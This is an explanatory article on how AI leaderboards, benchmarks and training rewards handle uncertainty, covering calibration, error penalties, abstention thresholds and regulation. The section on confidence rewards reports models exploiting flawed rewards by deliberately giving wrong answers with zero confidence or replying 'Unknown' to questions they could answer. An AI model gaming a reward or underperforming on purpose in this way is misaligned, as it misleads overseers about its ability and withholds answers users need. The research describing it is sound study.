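Ackermann and Emanuilov also say that a transformer can't decline to answer because it must always produce more text. But "I don't know" is text, and they concede that a model can learn to produce it, though they regard such abstentions as just another pattern. It matters more to a user whether the model abstains on questions it would have got wrong, and the experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* shows that it can.

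A weaker version of their objection still holds. Better incentives reduced the model's errors in that experiment but did not come close to eliminating them, since it was still wrong on about 60 percent of the questions it chose to answer. An outside check can do better on facts in its knowledge source. Kalai and colleagues themselves describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know".

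Such a system would still need a leaderboard that gives credit for abstaining. Suppose an outside check blocks 30 of a model's answers, all unsupported, and three of them would have been correct by luck. An accuracy leaderboard would score the model three points lower with the check than without it.

<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: the brief's results for the SimpleQA experiment (scores, penalties, model names) are left out. No page supplied here carries them; the researcher was refused the Nature article and left the question of using its copies to you. Only the design given in the code notes is reported. -->

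## AI benchmarks and training methods that score uncertainty

A few AI benchmarks give models a reason to express uncertainty. Some require a confidence level with each answer and compare it with the results, much as weather services check their rain probabilities. Others deduct points for wrong answers. A model can do well on one design and badly on another because they reward different things.

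### Stated confidence in Humanity's Last Exam

Models taking Humanity's Last Exam must state their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100 percent. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the exam's organizers, who are the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, calculate calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and taking the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score. The error is in percentage points, and zero is best. The table gives results from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page. The last column shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would get if it stated 93 percent confidence in every answer.

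| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error from always saying 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 90 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 47 |
| Second-ranked entry | 46.5% | 20 | 47 |
| Top-ranked entry | 54.8% | 39 | 38 |

The calibration error fell by 50 points between GPT-4o and the top-ranked entry, but that doesn't by itself show that the newer model is better at judging whether its answers are right. A model that was always 93 percent confident would have had the same drop if it had simply got more answers right. The second-ranked entry is better evidence of progress because it is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with less than half the calibration error. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so this entry's average confidence was at most about 67 percent.

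The organizers' choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. They rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer, which removed many cases where high confidence would have been justified. Judging a forecaster only on days when the forecast failed would have a similar effect. The filtering didn't use newer models, so it distorts their results less.

A model can also have a low calibration error but lack resolution. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right. Model A assigns 50 percent confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 95 percent confidence to its answers on half of the questions and gets 45 of those 50 right. It assigns 25 percent to its answers on the other half and gets 5 of those 50 right.

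| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 11 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Model A has the lower calibration error, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B's scores identify a group of 50 answers, 90 percent of which are correct. Model B also has a much better Brier score.

The Scale Labs leaderboard lists no calibration error for two of its top 15 entries. Calibration counted for more on a dashboard that the Center for AI Safety launched in late 2025. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, miscalibration on the exam was one of six tests averaged into the dashboard's Risk Index. A developer could improve that part of the index by training a model to behave like Model A.

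### An index that subtracts errors

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, deducts points instead of asking for confidence. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, with 6,000 short questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A grading model sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and abstentions (*a*). The main score is:

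Net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50 percent. But models are instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that took this literally and abstained when 60 percent sure would score lower, on average, than one that answered.

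When the benchmark launched, a program that never answered would have come fourth out of 36 models. Scores have since risen a long way. On a harder set of questions introduced in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how many answers Carbon and Fable 5.1 got right and wrong, and how they would compare under other penalties:

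| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Partially correct or abstained | 37 | 10 |
| Score with no error penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (the index) | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

The two models' ranking changes when the penalty for a wrong answer is roughly half a point. Someone who checks every answer anyway might sensibly prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who can't check would be much better off with Carbon. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and it can't show how either model would respond if told that the penalty was different.

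A model can earn a high net score through knowledge alone. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

Artificial Analysis publishes a separate hallucination rate to show this:

Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The rate's name is easy to misread, because the rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right. Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, a rate of about 69 percent, but only about a quarter of all the answers it gave were wrong. A model can also lower its rate by refusing to answer. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1 percent.

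AbstentionBench tests a different skill, recognizing when a question shouldn't be answered. Many of its questions have no good answer, for example because they lack information or rest on a false premise (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). A model may recognize that France had no king in 1950 and still be unable to tell whether it has remembered a real king's birthday correctly.

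Developers choose which results to publicize. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* opens with scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on ExploitBench. None of these figures shows what the model does when it doesn't know an answer. An opening paragraph shows what a company wants readers to notice first, but it is weak evidence of what the company measures.

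### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Open rubrics, which state how confident a model should be before it answers, work only if models adjust to that threshold. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that all four scored worse than a program that always abstains at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent.

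Moon tested smaller, open models in more detail. The main experiment used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. Each prompt stated a threshold *t* and the scoring rule: 1 point for a correct answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by (1 − *t*) gives the familiar scale of 1, 0 and −*t*/(1 − *t*), so the best policy is the same under both scales.

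Some prompts also included an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at a threshold of 75 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent had almost no effect on abstention with the line and slightly reduced it without the line. An evaluator who saw only the 91 percent abstention rate might conclude that the models were following a strict rule, when they were mostly reacting to the wording.

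Abstention was already at 93 percent, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other models, four of which abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of questions with the line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points.

Without the line, the models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. Such reversals affected 13.5 percent of questions on average and 40 percent for the worst model. A model that followed the rule and kept the same beliefs would not do this, although stating the threshold might itself have changed the models' beliefs.

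A model could fail because it can't estimate its chance of being right or because it doesn't apply the threshold. To separate these, Moon showed each model an answer it had given earlier, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where a model that applies the threshold perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained no question. Some models' choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability, so the test doesn't fully isolate failure to apply the threshold.

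Passing this test didn't guarantee good behavior either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention on real questions rose by only 3.4 points from the lowest threshold to the highest.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

The alternative is to let the model answer everything and have a separate program decide which answers to show. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. Moon then recalibrated these probabilities using questions with known answers, as one might read a biased forecaster's 70 percent as 40, and showed only answers whose recalibrated confidence was above the threshold.

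| Threshold | Share answered, "I abstain" line | Accuracy of those answers | Share answered, outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Here the share of questions answered falls as the threshold rises, but only because the program makes it fall. Scores were clearly better with the outside threshold at 50 percent, mainly because many more questions were answered. At 75 percent the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

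The correction also depended on the questions used to make it. When Moon calibrated the program on trivia questions from TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program showed too many wrong answers. At a threshold of 75 percent, it scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

Terven and colleagues compared this approach with training the model itself to abstain. They used Qwen3-14B and, for a threshold t, gave a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, running the training three times for each. They also trained a checker to predict whether the original model's answers were correct. The table averages results at thresholds of 65 and 85 percent, which they did not use in the reinforcement learning.

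| Method | Score on TriviaQA | Share answered | Wrong among those answered | Score on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Best version from reinforcement learning | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own confidence, recalibrated | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Trained checker | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

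The checker answered 50% more questions than the recalibrated filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. It had learned something about which answers to trust, so it improved resolution as well as calibration. The gain didn't carry over fully to NQ-Open, a second set of questions, where every method scored worse than abstaining. Overly strict grading explains part of the shortfall, since a review of 150 replies found that the automatic grader had wrongly marked 40 as errors. After those grades were corrected, the checker's advantage on TriviaQA was almost unchanged, and its score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero.

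Reinforcement learning made the model answer far less often but didn't teach it to follow the threshold. When the threshold rose from 65 to 85 percent, the share of TriviaQA questions the best version answered fell by only 2 percentage points. A version whose reward never changed with the threshold showed the same small drop, so tying the reward to the threshold probably didn't cause it. With the checker, the share answered fell from about 41 to 21 percent.

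The training method may explain this. It samples eight replies to a question and reinforces those that receive higher rewards than the others. If all eight are answers, raising the threshold *t* lowers every reward by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. The model can learn what a higher threshold means only when some of its replies are abstentions.

Moon had partial success training a model on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. After training at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, the model answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold but only 17 percent at the more lenient 30 percent threshold. Training at four thresholds corrected the order, so that the model answered more questions at lower thresholds. But adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" made both versions answer more than 90 percent of questions at a threshold of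 75 percent, up from 5 percent or less. The skill is learnable, since He and colleagues did get a model to follow stated thresholds, but Moon's result suggests it may disappear when someone rewords the prompt.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. The simplest method rewards correctness and subtracts the squared error in the stated confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, credit this reward to Damani and colleagues, who proved that it encourages both accuracy and calibration. As far as Tan and colleagues know, Damani and colleagues were also the first to succeed in training a language model for reasoning and calibration together. If the model states a confidence of *c*, it receives:

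Reward if right = 1 − (1 − c)²
Reward if wrong = −c²

If its real chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is:

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The first term rewards knowledge because p² grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be right. The second term rewards honesty, since the model avoids a penalty only when it states c = p.

This reward also avoids having to choose a single penalty. It equals a weighted average of the scores the model would get on the same question under open rubrics with every threshold from 0 to 100 percent, if it answered whenever its confidence was above the threshold. Each threshold *t* has a weight of 2(1 − t). Tan and colleagues proved that every reward of this safe kind is a weighted average of such scores, apart from a constant added for right or wrong answers.

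Small changes to the reward can make it exploitable. Tan and colleagues trained several small models with different rewards. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on questions about supplied texts from which the researchers had removed some passages.

| Reward | Expected reward if honest | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 63% | 21% |
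| Correctness minus squared error | p² | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | p(2p − 1) | 53% | 10% |
| Minus squared error, nothing for correctness | −p(1 − p) | 0% | 0% |

The last reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. It is a proper score, yet it destroyed the model's accuracy. A model that is 60 percent sure of its answer can expect a reward of −0.24 if it gives that answer and states its confidence honestly. It can get 0, the best possible reward, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Weather forecasters can't do this because they don't control the weather. A language model chooses both the answer and the confidence, so the reward must also favor correct answers.

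Doubling the squared error creates a milder version of the same problem. When *p* is below one half, an honest answer has a negative expected reward, so the model scores higher by failing on purpose. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models trained with exploitable rewards ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

A user might welcome that reply from a model that is less than 50 percent sure, and it would be the right reply under an open rubric with a 50 percent threshold. But on one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty cut accuracy on easy questions from 53 percent to almost zero, so the model had also stopped answering questions it could often get right. On another set, the penalty did almost no harm. The formula shows that a reward can be exploited but doesn't predict whether a particular model will learn to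 exploit it.

The safe rewards kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training in most of the tests. Some of them penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and models trained with those were generally more overconfident. Correctness-only training, which doesn't score confidence, produced the most overconfident models. All of these models had about 4 billion parameters or fewer, and every question had an answer that a program could mark right or wrong. If the program marks good answers as errors, as it did in the test by Terven and colleagues, the model will learn to assign low confidence to correct answers.

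<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: no page supplied here covers HELM's calibration metric, AbstentionBench's results, Damani and colleagues' own experimental results, or any system card, so the section leaves these out. -->

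## What the institutions that changed had in common, and what AI evaluation has

Glenn Brier published his score in 1950, but the US Weather Bureau did not begin its national program of rain probabilities until 1965, so a good score alone was not enough to change how the Bureau worked. The table compares that program with three attempts that ended and with today's AI leaderboards on eight conditions that could help an institution reward honest uncertainty. The entries are judgments based on the earlier accounts. A dash means the condition doesn't apply or evidence is lacking.

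| Condition | Weather Bureau rain forecasts | US intelligence prediction market | Bank of England fan charts | SAT error penalty | AI accuracy leaderboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precisely defined event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For short answers |
| Fast and frequent outcomes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proper score | Yes | Roughly | No | Partly | No |
| Simple reference to beat | Yes | – | No | Yes | Rarely |
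| Feedback to those scored | Yes | Yes | No | Little | Yes |
| Scorekeeper with authority | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Trial before publication | Yes | Yes | – | – | Easy to arrange |
| Users who can act on probabilities | Yes | Few | Few | No | Some |
| Result | Still in use | Ended in 2020 | Ended after a 2024 review | Ended in 2016 | – |

### Conditions that were present when change failed

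Every attempt that ended had met some of the conditions. The College Board could check each SAT answer against a key and fully controlled the score, but it used that control to drop the penalty for wrong answers. Having an institution with authority over scoring helps only as long as its leaders want to reward honest abstention.

The US intelligence prediction market had precisely worded questions but no lasting sponsor. The Bank of England's fan charts had few users, and no committee member gained or lost from their accuracy. University College London's certainty-based marking met most of the conditions, but few teachers elsewhere copied it.

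Good forecasts don't require every condition either. Canadian intelligence analysts did well without any routine scoring, though they were underconfident.

The Weather Bureau differed mainly in how it introduced the change. A national director asked for probabilities, forecasters practiced in private for six months, and regional offices sent stations their scores every month. The European weather center ECMWF also succeeded, but its ensemble took about two decades to become routine. Two successes in one field can't show which condition mattered most. In both, however, someone with authority scored the forecasts and sent the scores to people who could improve them.

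### How AI evaluation compares

AI evaluators get outcomes faster than any of these institutions did. One run of SimpleQA produces 4,326 answers. If a model spread them evenly over ten confidence levels, an evaluator could measure its calibration at each level to within about 5 percentage points.

This advantage depends on correct answer keys. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Wrong keys can do much more damage when errors carry a penalty. Suppose a model answers every question correctly but 5 percent of the keys are wrong. Its accuracy falls from 100 to 95 percent, while its score with an error penalty of 9 falls from 100 to 50.

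Errors in an answer key also worsen measured calibration, because they make justified confidence look like overconfidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service test. Almost every AI agent then scored better at predicting its own successes and failures.

Free-form answers are harder to score because a long reply can mix true and false claims. Srijith Ravikumar's *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore limits its proposals to questions with discrete answers, and acknowledges that much of the unreliability people meet in practice falls outside that scope.

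Test questions also leak into training data. A model that has memorized a test will answer it accurately and confidently, so it will look well calibrated even if it is overconfident elsewhere. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists such leaks among the reasons to distrust coding scores, which companies use to choose products. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail that includes checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner set of questions.

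Authority over the score is the condition that AI evaluation meets least well. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, official leaderboards collect results that developers upload themselves. *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports that an audit of 1,108 such results in October 2026 found none marked as verified. The company that ran the audit makes a model that led 11 of the 44 leaderboards, and those results weren't marked as verified either.

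### Proposals for leaderboards

Ravikumar, who works at Amazon but wrote independently of it, proposed four changes in September 2026:

- Score correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and publish the ranking at several error penalties.
- Report how often each model abstains as a main result.
- Report results separately for different kinds of questions, including some that a model can't answer, such as the current time when it has no clock.
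- Publish calibration error and the Brier score beside accuracy.

He argues that these changes work best together. HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, already reports calibration among its measures, but he thinks such partial reforms haven't changed what the main rankings reward.

To show the effect, Ravikumar rescored published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024, all now outdated. The table shows four of them, and the last column is the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

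| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 2 | Beats always abstaining if the penalty is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | −5.4 | −53.5 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | −22.6 | −83.4 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | −7.2 | −43.3 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | −13.6 | −32.9 | 0.30 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

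With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet beats all seven other models despite getting fewer than 6% of the questions right, because it abstained on three-quarters of them. The always-abstain row shows that at this penalty none of the models was worth consulting on these questions. Without that row, readers might take Claude 3 Sonnet's first place as a recommendation.

Rescoring covers every way of rewarding the three outcomes. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking, so only the size of the penalty relative to the reward for a correct answer matters. But the models gave these answers without knowing the penalty, so testing whether they can adapt to it requires a new run with an open rubric.

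*Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a memory test for models that process images and text, does this with thresholds of 25 and 80 percent. It counts replies that ran out of space or didn't follow the required format as abstentions, so a high abstention rate on such a test may reflect technical failures as well as caution.

Models that state their confidence need a different reference, the equivalent of climatology. The simplest one assigns the model's usual accuracy to every answer as its confidence. For a model that is right 55 percent of the time, this gives a Brier score of 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. If the model's own confidence scores give a higher, and therefore worse, Brier score, users would be better off with the constant 55 percent. The evaluator should calculate the usual accuracy from earlier questions so that the skill score stays proper.

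Reports of calibration on answered questions should also give the abstention rate. A model that answers only when it is sure may look better calibrated than one that attempts every question, so Ravikumar would make a strict comparison only between models that answer the same share of questions.

The costs fall on different people:

| Change | Who could make it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore existing results at several penalties | Leaderboard operators | Grading abstentions separately from errors |
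| Repeat the test with each penalty stated | Operators or developers | One full run for each penalty |
| Publish abstention and calibration | Operators, developers and researchers | Asking for confidence and agreeing on a formula |
| Separate question types and add unanswerable questions | Benchmark designers | Human labeling |
| List always-abstain and base-rate entries | Leaderboard operators | Almost none, though developers below them may object |
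| Keep test questions private | Public institutes or independent testers | Secure testing and less outside checking |

In July 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a voluntary program that tests models on hidden data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Keeping test questions private reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking for errors in the answer key. An operator could release old questions for inspection as it replaces them with new ones.

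Ravikumar also warns that rewarding abstention could hide unequal service. A model might abstain more on medical questions in Swahili than in English because it knows less or because it is needlessly cautious. He suggests comparing the abstention rate and the accuracy of the answers given in each language, on equally difficult questions. If the Swahili answers are more accurate than the English ones, the model is probably too cautious in Swahili.

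He would introduce the new scores beside the old ones and move them to the main ranking only after they proved informative. Like the Weather Bureau's private trial, this would give everyone time to find faults before the results affected reputations.

### The case for keeping accuracy first

The main advantage of accuracy as a headline metric is that a model can't get a high score by declining to answer. Accuracy also allows comparisons with older results and doesn't require anyone to choose a penalty for wrong answers.

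Calibration would be a much worse headline metric, because it can rank a model that is almost never right above one that is right far more often. In one test by Tan and colleagues, a model rewarded only for its Brier score had a calibration error below 1 percentage point and an accuracy of 0.55 percent. A model trained only to be correct had a calibration error of 46 points but answered 44 percent of the questions correctly.

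Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also reduced guessing through later training, without any change to the main leaderboards. Ravikumar calls this the strongest objection to his position that leaderboards must change first. He replies that training models to reason reduced their abstention by an average of 24 percent in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, but that average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence for his position. He would drop the claim that reform is necessary if later training alone brought errors below 10 percent on a suitable test of unanswerable questions.

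A modest compromise is to keep ranking models by accuracy and print each model's share of wrong answers next to it. Readers could then calculate the score under any penalty for wrong answers. Developers competing for first place would still have a reason to make their models guess, but everyone could see how many wrong answers those models gave.

### How users respond to uncertainty

Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid abstention. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with replies that were true, false or refusals. On a satisfaction scale from 1 to 5, participants rated true answers on average about 0.75 points above false ones, and answers of either kind almost 2 points above refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate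 than the true ones.

Explaining a refusal, for example by saying the system had found conflicting information, helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals among the 18 replies, an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. Even when refusals were rare and explained, average satisfaction across all replies was 3.21, compared with 3.38 for a system that never refused.

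Participants did not trust a system's answers more when it sometimes refused to answer. They had no reason to, because refusals replaced true and false answers equally, so half of the remaining answers were still false in every version of the experiment. The refusals therefore gave users none of the protection that well-chosen refusals would. Participants also lost nothing if they believed a false answer. The results show that people dislike refusals, but not how they would treat a system whose refusals saved them from serious mistakes.

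Hedging can also lower trust in both right and wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedges made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but did not improve accuracy. A developer who adds hedges without improving resolution may therefore lead users to reject good answers.

An answer that expresses doubt may be more acceptable than a refusal. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites a study in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to more trust, satisfaction and success than overconfident or underconfident ones. In another study, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions.

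Showing users an AI's uncertainty can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer led people to check fewer outside sources. Verbal labels have the same problem that Kent found in intelligence reports. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean.

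Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, so users' preferences can affect how the models behave. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated an average confidence of 88 percent but were right 79 percent of the time. It suggests that such training may increase overconfidence if people prefer assured answers. Television forecasters faced similar pressure from viewers.

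### Who could require better calibration

Large buyers are well placed to ask for calibration because they know how much harm an error would do them. An office that drafts slogans can tolerate more guessing than one that answers questions about benefits, and each could set its own penalty for errors when comparing products.

The US government has taken a small step in this direction. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a White House memo on purchasing, requires new federal contracts for language models to address several principles, including that models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Agencies may ask vendors for test scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But the memo requires no calibration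 score, exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

An article in Lawfare objects that language models have no mechanism for determining whether a statement is true. An agency could still test whether a model's stated confidence matches its results, so the reply to Ackermann and Emanuilov applies here too.

Standards bodies could give buyers a common test. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark testing. Princeton University researchers pointed out that the draft did not tell evaluators to ask models for their confidence, and urged NIST to add this. Their study of 14 models found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025, while overall reliability, which included calibration, barely improved.

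The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) recommends baselines and private questions. The paper's instructions for designing a test include checking the calibration of the grader, which is often another AI model, but not the calibration of the model being tested.

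European law concentrates on accuracy too. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions. The article does not mention calibration. The rules apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so regulators still have time to explain which metrics they expect.

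Spain's AI supervisory agency has gone further in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025), which says providers must document a model's uncertainty and recommends comparing results with trivial baselines. A formal European standard could make these practices common, but work on the accuracy standard began only in August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body.

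The Act also gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Safety testing under the Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models focuses on systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms, so ordinary factual overconfidence is not its main focus. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), developers who sign the code must generally have independent evaluators assess those risks. They must also give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the raw scores used to calculate the probability of each possible next word. Evaluators could use these scores to study a model's confidence without relying on its statements about itself.

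Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators closer access in late 2026. If that access extends to unreleased versions of a model, the evaluators could compare how often each version guesses and record which one the company released. That would help show whether accuracy leaderboards lead developers to release models that guess.
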